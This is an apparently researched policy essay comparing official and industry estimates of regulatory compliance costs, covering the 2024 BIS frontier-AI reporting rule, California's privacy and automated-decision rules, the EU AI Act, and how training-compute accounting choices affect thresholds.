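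Comparing industry's forecasts with the agency's for the same rules helps a little in explaining why agency estimates are wrong. Simpson describes a 1980 study of capital spending under five EPA rules by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett. He reports that industry's forecast was too high in four cases and the EPA's in three, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In a 2002 comparison of rules on fuels and vehicles, the EPA's forecasts were usually too high but tended to be closer to the actual price changes than industry's were. Agencies may therefore have corrected only some of industry's exaggeration. But the same pattern would appear if the EPA had made its own estimates and, like industry, ignored cheaper methods.

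Fraas and colleagues didn't test explanations based on officials' motives, because their data couldn't settle them. For one of the rules they studied, however, the EPA's original analysis rules out the possibility that companies hid a cheaper way to comply. In 2004 the EPA limited toxic emissions from painting cars, and it forecast that most plants would install expensive equipment to capture the fumes. The manufacturers mostly switched to cleaner paints at much lower cost, and several had been working on such paints before the EPA issued the rule. The EPA's analysis had acknowledged that new paints would be cheaper, so the agency knew about the option but misjudged how many plants would take it.

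## The 2024 federal reporting rule for frontier developers

None of the rules in those samples dealt with AI. The closest federal case is a reporting rule for frontier developers that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024. BIS estimated the burden hours, and three trade associations objected that the estimate was too low. BIS apparently never finalized the rule, so the estimate can't be checked against the hours developers actually spent complying.

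### What developers would have had to report

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models whose abilities could seriously threaten security or public safety. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to check whether US industry can support national defense.

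The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a company to email BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planning to do either within six months. A cluster would have counted if its machines were linked by very fast connections and its theoretical maximum speed was above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

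BIS would then have sent the company detailed questions about its current and planned training, its physical security and cybersecurity, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to make any corrections BIS demanded, and seven days to answer any follow-up questions. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. Failing to comply could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*.

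The proposal would have required companies to report test results, but not to run new tests or get approval before training or releasing a model. The direct cost would therefore have been mostly staff time.

### Where the 5,000 hours might have come from

BIS estimated a burden of 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents". Elsewhere in the notice, it put the number of companies above the thresholds at zero to 15. It didn't give the hours per company or show how it reached the total. The table divides the 5,000 hours among different numbers of companies and uses the $150 hourly wage from the earlier hypothetical example.

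| Companies covered | Hours per company per year | Hours per company per quarter | Yearly cost per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | $75,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | $150,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 | $750,000 |

If BIS had multiplied hours per company by its own range of zero to 15 companies, its totals would have started at zero. It may have assumed 10 companies at 500 hours each, or five at 1,000, since 15 companies would mean an odd 333 hours each, but that is a guess. It is also unclear whether "new" means every company the rule would cover or only those that hadn't answered an earlier BIS survey. If it means only those, the estimate leaves out the companies that had answered.

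At $150 an hour, the estimated 5,000 hours a year would cost $750,000. BIS called the rule significant, which made it subject to OIRA review, but the dollar threshold for a full regulatory impact analysis was then $200 million. Staff time alone would have reached that threshold only if the true cost was more than 260 times the estimate. Executive Order 12866 requires a shorter assessment of costs and benefits for other significant rules, so BIS may have sent one to OIRA. In the notice, BIS gave no dollar cost and did not quantify the benefits, such as learning whether models were reliable enough for military products.

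At $750,000 a year, the reports would have broken even if they lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by 0.075 percentage points. If the true cost was ten times higher, the reduction would have had to be 0.75 points. Even a large error in the estimated hours might not have changed whether the rule was worth its cost, but nobody published an estimate of how much the reports would reduce the risk.

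BIS also planned to collect the reports under an existing paperwork clearance for its surveys of defense-related industries. It said the 5,000 additional hours required no change to the burden or cost estimates for that clearance. The figure would probably have received less scrutiny under the existing clearance than in a request for a new one.

### The trade associations' objections

BIS took comments for 30 days, and all three associations dated theirs October 11, the last day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote that it had surveyed its members and that the estimate appeared to understate the burden. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* cited "industry experience" for its claim that BIS "vastly underestimates" the time involved. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) cited its members' experience and called the reports "considerably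 more time-intensive than estimated".

None of the three gave a figure of its own. The Chamber also didn't disclose how many members it surveyed, what it asked them, or whether any had a model or cluster large enough for the rule to apply.

All three associations divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and criticized the result, 333 hours per company. CCIA treated 15 as the expected number of companies, although BIS had given it as the top of a range. The Chamber called 333 hours the "maximum" that BIS believed each company would need, but it is the lowest average consistent with the notice. If the rule had covered five companies, BIS's estimate would have averaged 1,000 hours per company.

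The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* didn't mention the hours. The center, part of a technology policy think tank, objected that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Some groups wanted more reporting, which would have taken developers more time. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, for expanded quarterly reports. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended additional reports after any rapid breakthrough by a developer. Another commenter may have given BIS a different number of hours, perhaps privately, since the bureau let companies submit confidential versions of their comments.

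### Manipulation or fair criticism

If the Chamber had only wanted BIS to make an accurate estimate, it would probably have sent its survey results. A figure might well have persuaded the bureau, since the Agriculture Department raised its estimate for organic food labels based on a trade association's informal figures.

An association might leave out a number because it would look small, though there is no evidence that any of these associations reasoned this way. If each developer expected to spend 3,000 hours a year, nine times the figure the associations complained about, the cost at $150 an hour would be $450,000. That is a small sum for a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and it sounds less serious than the phrase "vastly underestimates." The associations had innocent reasons for not giving a number. BIS hadn't published the questions it would ask, so members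 could only guess how long the answers would take. Members may also have been reluctant to share staffing details with an association that represents their competitors.

The associations may have been right that the estimate was too low. The Chamber listed five groups of staff who would have to contribute: those who manage computing infrastructure, develop models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing, and give legal advice. The estimate of 83 hours a quarter, divided equally among these groups, gives each about 17 hours, which seems short for describing the security of a training run and having a lawyer check the answers. With five companies, each group would have 50 hours, which is more plausible. Developers would also already have had many of the test results. For activities they had reported before, they might have needed to send only changes, though the associations complained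 that the notice was unclear about this.

On the published evidence, the comments look more like advocacy than input manipulation. The associations gave BIS no figure to use in its estimate, and they openly cited the hours as a reason to require less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while the other two would have accepted annual or twice-yearly ones. But a high total doesn't show how much time less frequent reporting would save. If a developer needed 700 hours for its first set of answers and 100 for each of three updates, annual reporting would save at most 300 of the 1,000 hours in the first year. None of the associations broke down the hours this way.

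BIS wanted the rule adopted, so it had a motive to underestimate the rule's cost, and it didn't show its calculation either. But it had little to gain from a low estimate of the hours, because even a much higher one would have been far below the threshold for a full analysis.

### The survey developers had already answered

BIS could have gotten better evidence from companies it had already surveyed. On January 26, 2024, it had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. BIS described the survey as a pilot for the proposed rule in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies that responded could have estimated how many hours they had spent on it.

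BIS could have asked the companies for those hours with one extra question. It didn't disclose whether it did, or whether the survey informed its estimate. The companies would still have had a reason to exaggerate, because the executive order had already called for reporting "on an ongoing basis". But a company may have timesheets for work it has already done, and BIS could have used the completed surveys to judge whether the claimed hours were plausible. It would then have had to adjust the figure, since updating a report every quarter takes a different amount of work from answering a survey once.

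Some association members probably had the same evidence. SIIA's comment discusses questions on benchmarks, outside evaluators and pauses in development, which suggests that some of its members had seen or answered the survey. The "experience" it cites may have come from that survey.

Outsiders would have had trouble checking an estimate based on the survey. BIS promised that everything companies submitted under the rule would be protected by section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. If the 5,000 hours came from survey answers, confidentiality might explain why BIS showed no calculation, although BIS could probably have described its method without identifying any company. The notice did not bar developers from publishing their own hours, or associations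 from publishing an average for their members.

All three associations also pressed BIS on whether the reports would be exempt from public-records requests. Their security concern was fair, because BIS planned to receive the quarterly notices by email. A leak of a developer's training plans could cost it far more than the staff time spent on reporting, and neither BIS nor the associations put a figure on that risk. But information about a developer's staff hours is much less sensitive than information about its security arrangements, and BIS offered both the same protection.

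### Federal AI rules since January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. DLA Piper (2025) noted four days later that he also intended to review all of Biden's AI guidance. The Defense Production Act still allowed the government to demand information from developers, but the order telling the Commerce Department to do so was no longer in force. AGORA, a tracker of AI laws, had listed the rule as not finalized in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the proposal since then, so it apparently never had to defend or revise the 5,000-hour estimate in response to the comments.

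A week before Trump took office, BIS issued a much broader rule on AI exports, known as the AI diffusion rule. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, as the law firm King & Spalding explains, required licenses to export the weights of closed models (those whose weights aren't public) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, before the public could comment. The official record from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) classes it as significant and lists 67 comments but no supporting documents. Any cost estimate would therefore have been in the 41-page notice, and nobody could have disputed it before the rule took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to meet some of the requirements, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion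 Rule* (2025) reports that the department told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

The department has since gone back to regulating chips. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule on worldwide chip permits after an interagency review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department doesn't appear to have published a cost estimate for the draft. In November it issued an interim final rule on chip sales to data centers abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Like the diffusion rule, an interim final rule can take effect before the agency considers any comments.

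The White House has relied on voluntary reviews of frontier models. Its executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Officials finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. A voluntary framework doesn't need a regulatory impact analysis, and outsiders can't estimate the cost of this one without seeing its terms. A 30-day wait could easily take up more than 333 hours of a developer's staff time.

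No federal agency appears to have published a newer estimate of what it would cost frontier developers to report on their models. An agency may soon have to, because a House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). If Congress passed the bill, the agency in charge might start from BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours, even though BIS never published a basis for it.

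## Competing estimates of the cost of AI rules in California and Europe

The trade associations that criticized BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours never offered one of their own. In California and the European Union, by contrast, interested parties have published rival cost estimates for the same AI rules. These rules mostly cover ordinary business uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so the hours don't apply to frontier developers. But the disputes show that one party's total can be many times another's for the same rule, often without any disagreement about how long the work takes.

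### California's official estimate

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. In 2024 it proposed rules that would require businesses to conduct yearly cybersecurity audits, assess risks before certain uses of personal information, and let people opt out of some automated decisions about them. California requires an economic analysis of any rule with an impact above $50 million. The agency wanted the rules, so it stood to gain from low cost and high benefit estimates. It commissioned the analysis from economists at the consulting firm Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and at California State University, Sacramento.

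*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) counts 52,326 California businesses under the privacy law and estimates that complying would cost them about $3.5 billion in the first year. The table shows the three largest new duties. The other $369 million comes from updates to existing privacy rules, such as showing customers that an opt-out request has gone through.

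| Duty | Businesses | Hours per business | Hourly rate | First-year cost | Origin of the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audit | 25,167 | 750, 1,000 or 1,250, rising with revenue | $75, $150 or $290 | $2.05 billion | Conversations with industry experts |
| Risk assessment | 13,082 to 52,326 | 120 | $56.40 | $207 million | Communication with industry sources |
| Automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | 240 to 360 | $91.14 | $835 million | The economists' own judgment |

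About two-thirds of the first-year total therefore rests on hours supplied by industry, which here includes more than the businesses that would have to comply. In the section on benefits, the economists quote professional cybersecurity auditors, who would gain customers from the rule. If the same people supplied the audit hours, their motive was more mixed than that of a regulated firm. A high figure could bring them more work per client, but it would also make the rule harder to pass.

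The 120 hours cover only the work of organizing and recording the results of a risk assessment. Behnke and colleagues said that a complete assessment usually takes several employees months, but they reasoned that existing law already requires businesses to weigh the harms and benefits of using personal data. They valued each hour at the simple average of the hourly wages of clerks ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which gives $6,768 per business. They acknowledged that a business might need several assessments but made no assumption about how many, because they expected the first to account for most of the cost.

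The estimate for automated decisions, the duty closest to AI regulation, rests on guesses about both hours and coverage. They had no industry figure, so they supposed that a business would need about one quarter to comply and multiplied 60 working days by four to six hours a day, using the hours from the other two duties as a rough guide. They also didn't know how many businesses used such technology, so they calculated the cost for 25, 50 and 100 percent of the 52,326 businesses and averaged the three results, which amounts to assuming that 58 percent would have to comply.

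### What the state counted as a benefit

Against these costs, the economists set savings of $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. All of the savings come from less cybercrime, which they expected the audits and risk assessments to prevent. The calculation for each year is short:

savings = reported losses × 5 × 12.6 percent

The economists projected the reported losses from FBI data on seven kinds of cybercrime in California. They multiplied these losses by five because the FBI had found that only about 20 percent of the victims of one ransomware group reported the crime. The 12.6 percent comes from an IBM survey, in which data breaches cost organizations with a high level of noncompliance that much more than average. For 2036, multiplying the projected reported losses of $105.2 billion by five and then by 12.6 percent gives the $66.3 billion.

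The agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* says the agency lacked the information to reliably value the benefits to consumers, such as more control over their data and less discrimination. The rules on automated decisions therefore appear in the totals with a first-year cost of $835 million and no benefit. The full package looks like very good value because of the cybercrime savings, but those savings can't show whether the AI-related part was worth its cost.

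### The Chamber's critique

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which represents businesses that would have to comply, asked two consultants to review the analysis. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) concluded that the rules would probably cause a net loss. They mostly objected to what the state had counted. They didn't dispute the hours or offer their own ten-year total.

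On the cost side, they made three main objections:

- The state left out tens of thousands of businesses that sell to Californians but have no employees there. Including them could add several billion dollars in the first year.
- The hourly rates cover wages but not benefits such as health insurance, and the rates for outside auditors look low. Raising pay by 30 percent would add more than $1 billion.
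- The estimate omits most of the continuing cost of letting people opt out of automated decisions, such as running a manual process alongside the automated one. It also omits any slowdown in innovation.

The point about pay is sound for in-house staff, but the $150 rate for outside auditors already includes an allowance for downtime and profit. Staff wages account for roughly $2.4 billion of the first-year cost, so 30 percent for benefits would add about $0.7 billion. The increase passes $1 billion only if auditors' fees also rise by 30 percent, and the consultants gave little evidence for that.

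Behnke and colleagues estimated the effect on California businesses and acknowledged that out-of-state businesses would also have to comply. Leaving out those businesses' costs is defensible in a state analysis, but it makes the rules look cheaper than they are.

The innovation argument is much more speculative. The consultants cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7 percent, which for California would be $400 billion a year by 2036. They say that if the rules held back even a small fraction of that, the loss would be in the tens of billions. The arithmetic is correct, but they had no evidence of what fraction the rules would hold back.

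Their criticism of the savings is stronger. The economists projected cybercrime losses with the wrong kind of average. Losses from one common fraud, in which criminals take over business email accounts, grew 358 percent between 2016 and 2023. The economists divided 358 by eight years to get 44.8 percent a year, then compounded that rate into the future. At that rate, losses would have grown 13-fold over the seven years from 2016 to 2023, but they grew about 4.6-fold. The correct yearly rate is 24.3 percent. With similar corrections for the other crimes, the projection for reported losses in 2036 falls from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

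Genest and Williams say this cuts the savings in 2036 to $6.7 billion, although applying the state's formula to $9.2 billion gives $5.8 billion. Either figure is several times the yearly compliance cost, which the state put at less than $1 billion after the first year. The arithmetic error alone therefore doesn't turn the rules into a net loss.

That conclusion depends on rejecting the 12.6 percent figure, which there are good reasons to doubt. The IBM figure comes from comparing organizations that differ in many ways, and it doesn't measure the effect of a government introducing audits. The consultants also checked the two studies in the state's bibliography that came closest to measuring an effect on successful attacks. They reported that one didn't measure audit quality, and the other found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks.

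They also noticed that the economists had used two baselines. The economists assumed that existing law already made businesses do most of the work of a risk assessment when they estimated costs, but credited the new rules with a large fall in cybercrime when they estimated savings. If businesses were already doing the work, the rules should prevent less crime, and if they weren't, complying should cost more.

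### Where the $14 billion came from

In spring 2025 the Chamber campaigned against the rules with a page titled *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*. The page put the cost at $14 billion over ten years and attributed that figure to the agency, whose own ten-year total was $9.725 billion.

The official total includes $3.46 billion for the first year. The economists expected yearly costs to fall from about $930 million to about $460 million over the next nine years, averaging $696 million. Those nine years add $6.26 billion, bringing the ten-year total to $9.72 billion, or just under $1 billion a year.

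The Chamber's figure fits a different calculation, which adds $3.5 billion for the first year to ten more years at about $1 billion each. That would count the first year twice, because the $1 billion average already includes it. The Chamber didn't publish its working, so this is an inference. If it made this mistake, the official wording could have led to it. The agency's summary referred to "average annual ongoing costs of $1.0 billion", and the California Department of Finance (2024) described costs as "declining to" that average. But the summary also gave costs of $900 million for 2028 and $800 million for 2030, which can't be right if ongoing costs average $1 billion and fall over time.

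The campaign also quoted the state's forecast of 126,000 lost jobs by 2030. The economists had entered their compliance costs into a model of the whole economy, which projected that $3.5 billion of direct cost would reduce investment by $31 billion in the first year. An error in the estimated hours would therefore have affected the job figures. The campaign page left out the same model's prediction of more than 230,000 additional jobs by the tenth year. This is selective inclusion, since the number it quoted was accurate. In fairness to the Chamber, those later gains came from the inflated cybercrime savings.

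### How the estimate fell by half

CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking*, a formal comment filed in February 2025, asked the agency to regulate only decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom and some legislators also pressed for narrower rules. In May the agency's board voted unanimously to narrow them. According to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a republished CalMatters article, the new draft no longer regulated behavioral advertising and dropped the phrase "artificial intelligence". The rules on automated decisions would apply only where technology replaced or substantially replaced human judgment.

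The agency projected that the new draft would cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, the National Law Review reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) cited the state's revised cost estimate of $1.2 billion but still argued that the costs outweighed the benefits. The board voted in July to adopt the rules without further changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

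The table compares the ten-year costs. The 2024 column is rebuilt from the first-year and ongoing costs, and the final column comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

| Duty | Ten-year cost, 2024 draft | Ten-year cost, final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Risk assessments | $0.62 billion | $0.62 billion |
| Automated decisions | $2.5 billion | $0.45 billion |
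| Updates to existing rules | $0.37 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

The agency cut its estimate of the first-year cost for automated decisions from $834 million to $143 million entirely by lowering the number of businesses that would have to comply. It now assumed 10 percent of the 52,326, or 5,233, and multiplied that by the original midpoint of $27,342 per business. Narrowing the definition clearly reduced coverage, but the agency based the 10 percent on its own "knowledge and expertise" and cited no survey.

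The agency's estimate of audit costs fell partly because it changed its baseline. In 2024 the economists had assumed that between 10 and 50 percent of businesses, depending on revenue, already used a recognized security framework, which would save them 30 percent of the cost of an audit. In 2025 the agency applied that saving to every business, because existing law already requires reasonable security and "all businesses should already be using" such a framework. With the original business counts, this change alone lowers the cost of a first round of audits from $2.05 billion to $1.52 billion. That 26 percent cut is about as large as the 25 percent reduction in hours that the agency estimated from its changes to the audit requirements.

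This baseline describes what the law requires, even though the economists' own industry contacts had said that most businesses don't use such a framework. An analyst can reasonably leave out the cost of obeying an older law, but the agency should then have credited the audits with preventing less cybercrime. Instead, it raised its estimate of the ten-year savings from $186 billion to $282 billion.

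Although the agency attributed the increase to the growing effect of the rules after they are fully in place, it probably arose because the agency kept the growth rates that the Chamber's consultants had shown to be wrong and moved the forecast period one year later. The original savings ran from 2027 to 2036, while those in the agency's final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* run from 2028 to 2037. Estimated savings in the final year rose by 67 percent, from $66.3 billion to $111 billion, almost the same as the 66 percent annual growth that the economists had projected for losses from corporate data breaches.

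Business groups got much of what they wanted from this process. Their consultants argued that the official cost estimate was too low, but the agency halved it. The groups had more success with arguments about the agency's legal authority and the threat to innovation, and they had the governor's support. Consumer groups fought over what the rules should cover and left the cost figures to the agency and the Chamber. They opposed the narrowing of the rules, and one advocate at the Electronic Privacy Information Center told CalMatters that each draft had been weaker than the last.

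Nobody can check yet which estimate was closest. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, and the largest have until April 2028 to complete their first audits.

### Asking language models for the hours

An outsider with no access to businesses could ask an AI model to estimate compliance costs. Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, did this in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* for the 2024 California draft and BIS's proposed reporting rule. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and asked each how many hours a company would need to comply.

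| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333, if 15 companies share the total | 280 | 1,140 (Claude) and 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials did. That holds for the later years of the California rules, where the official figures look optimistic. The state assumed that a risk assessment would take 18 to 36 hours a year after the first year, while the models' answers ranged from 40 to 240 hours. The conclusion doesn't hold for the first year, where ChatGPT's answers were below the official figure for the federal rule and mostly below the one for automated decisions.

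The comparison for risk assessments also seems to mix two quantities. The official 120 hours cover only the work the rule adds to existing duties. Rinehart asked the models for the hours needed to comply, so their answers could easily cover a whole assessment. Behnke and colleagues would also have expected a higher figure for a whole assessment.

Nobody has tested the models' answers against hours that companies recorded. A model may be repeating estimates from its training data, including those of trade associations, so agreement between models isn't independent confirmation. The companies that develop the models would also have to comply with a frontier AI rule. There is no sign that any of them has trained a model to exaggerate compliance costs, but an agency that used one would again be getting its figures from the regulated industry.

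Rinehart's ten-year totals are at least five times too high. He puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion and that of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the official yearly figures he quotes for risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine, which adds up to at most $0.8 billion. For the automated-decision rules, they are $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million in each of the next nine, or at most $3.1 billion in all. He also discounted the costs to present value at 2 percent, which should have made his totals even smaller.

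| Estimate | Rinehart's ten-year total | Sum of the ten yearly costs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official figures | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.49–0.77 billion |
| Automated decisions, official figures | $18–28.3 billion | $2.0–3.1 billion |
| Risk assessments, if every covered business complies | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.83–1.31 billion |
| The same, with hours from Claude and Grok | $47.3–74.1 billion | $5.2–8.1 billion |

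In every row, his total is about 9.2 times the simple sum. Ten yearly payments, discounted at 2 percent with the first due immediately, have a present value of about 9.2 times one payment. He seems to have added up ten years of costs and then treated the result as the cost of a single year.

The mistake inflates both the models' figures and the state's, so it doesn't affect his comparison between them. He says that Claude and Grok implied costs for risk assessments about ten times the official ones. Part of that gap exists because he applied the models' hours to all 52,326 businesses, while the official figure assumes that 58 percent comply. If both assumed the same number of businesses, the models' figure would be about six times the official one.

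The state, the Chamber and Rinehart each appear to have published a serious arithmetic error that favored their own side. The state exaggerated the savings from its rules, while the Chamber and Rinehart exaggerated the cost of rules they disliked. The errors don't look like deliberate falsification, because a reader can find all three by comparing published numbers. More likely, people look harder for mistakes in results they don't like. An agency that receives a careless submission from one side may need the other side to find the error, as the Chamber's consultants did with the cybercrime losses.

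### The EU AI Act

The European dispute was about how widely to apply a single percentage. The AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices. Before proposing the Act in 2021, the European Commission paid for a study by a team led by Andrea Renda at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. The team estimated that meeting the Act's main requirements would add €29,277, or about 17 percent, to the cost of a typical €170,000 AI system if the company wasn't already doing any of the required work.

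The Commission, which wanted the law to pass, put lower figures in its proposal. It estimated that compliance would cost the supplier of the same €170,000 system €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It listed human oversight separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the system's users.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation claimed that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. The center belongs to a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. The claim drew on a European Commission study, which made it look like an official finding.

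Renda and two of his co-authors replied that September, pointing out that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that met none of the requirements beforehand. The Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. If a tenth of AI spending goes to such systems, a 17 percent overhead on them adds 1.7 percent to all AI spending, far from a 20 percent fall in investment. Renda and his co-authors had an interest in defending their own work, which the Commission had paid for, but they were right on this point. The center could still fairly have argued that the Commission's definition of high-risk would cover more systems than the Commission expected. California's agency faced the same question about coverage and guessed at the answer.

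Neither estimate was about frontier developers. The Future Society, a nonprofit that campaigned for the Act to cover general-purpose models, published an estimate for those models in December 2023, as negotiators were settling the final text. It put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in each model. The group had an interest in a low figure because opponents were warning that such duties would hold back European developers.

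The top of that range is 19 times the bottom, so the estimate is less precise than its decimal places make it look. Expressing the cost as a share of investment also makes it look small for the largest models, however much work compliance takes, and an agency writing a regulatory impact analysis would need the absolute amount. But even 1.34 percent of a €1 billion investment is €13.4 million, so direct compliance costs would have to be far above this estimate to be a heavy burden on a leading developer.

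By November 2025 the Commission was trying to show that it could reduce the burden of its own laws. It presented the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and said its digital proposals would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, so it can't be compared directly with the 2021 estimates for the AI Act.

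The Commission's motive had also reversed by 2025. A low estimate of compliance costs had helped it to propose the Act in 2021, but a high one now made the savings from amending it look larger. Delaying the duties also postpones any protection they would have given, and a total for administrative savings excludes that loss.

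## Compute and capability figures

The disputes in California and Europe were largely about how many businesses or systems a rule would cover. For a frontier AI rule, the number of firms in the cost formula depends heavily on training compute, because most of the proposals apply only above a compute threshold. Capability figures measure what a model can do, and they affect estimates of both costs and benefits. A more capable model can do more harm, so a rule that prevents the harm is worth more. The model is also more useful, so people lose more if the rule delays it.

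### What goes into a compute count

The main training run of a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters and trains on 13 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

Developers can easily calculate the compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training, but deciding what else to count is harder. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for post-training, which teaches a pre-trained model to reason or follow instructions, and for generating synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another. Epoch AI notes that regulations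 often leave this work out of the count.

The compute figure for a modified model also depends on whether a rule counts the original training. Suppose a startup uses 10^23 operations to adapt a free model that another company trained with 2 × 10^25. Under a threshold of 10^25, the startup is over the threshold if the rule counts the original training, but a hundred times below it if the rule counts only the startup's own work. California's SB 53 counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

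The developers have proposed their own answers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* describes the Forum as representing industry interests, and in early 2025 it knew of no other openly available guidelines on the subject. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends seven principles:

- Count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.
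- Calculate the total either from the model's design or from the chips used. The second method multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed.
- Leave out recomputation, where a developer repeats calculations to save memory.
- Leave out discarded versions and branches.
- Treat several models as one only if the developer has trained them together.
- Accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent.
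- Report only the best variant of each model in a set period, such as six months.

The case for leaving out recomputation is good, because regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability, and repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make the model more capable. The case for leaving out discarded branches is weaker, because developers learn from failed runs which settings to use in the successful one. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for leaving them out is that the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the opposite principle, that developers should count all the compute a project used, though it allows some approximations, as the Forum does.

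### How a model can drop below the line

The following hypothetical model starts with the pre-training run above. The threshold is 10^26 operations, as in the July FRONTIER text, or 10 in the table's units.

| Activity | Operations (× 10^25) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Post-training | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| A branch the developer abandoned | 0.8 | 10.7 |
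| Recomputation to save memory | 2.6 | 13.3 |

If the developer counts everything except recomputation, the model is 7 percent above the threshold. If it also leaves out the abandoned branch, as the Forum recommends, the model is 1 percent below and the rule doesn't apply. The seven principles don't mention synthetic data, so a developer that wanted a larger margin could leave that out as well and report 9.4.

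The 5 percent tolerance for approximations would also matter near the threshold. A developer with a full count of 10.4 could leave out some minor calculations and report 9.9, which is within the tolerance.

The choice between the Forum's two methods makes a much larger difference. Chips in a training run often reach about 40 percent of their peak speed. If that were true here, multiplying chip-days by peak speed would give 19.5 for pre-training alone, two and a half times the result from the formula. The Forum calls both methods valid but considers the formula more precise.

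A developer is manipulating its figures if it tries several counting methods and reports the lowest result without saying so. Following a published counting rule and stating which one was used is not manipulation, even if the result suits the developer. An agency can prevent most manipulation by writing the counting rule itself, though developers would then lobby over the wording.

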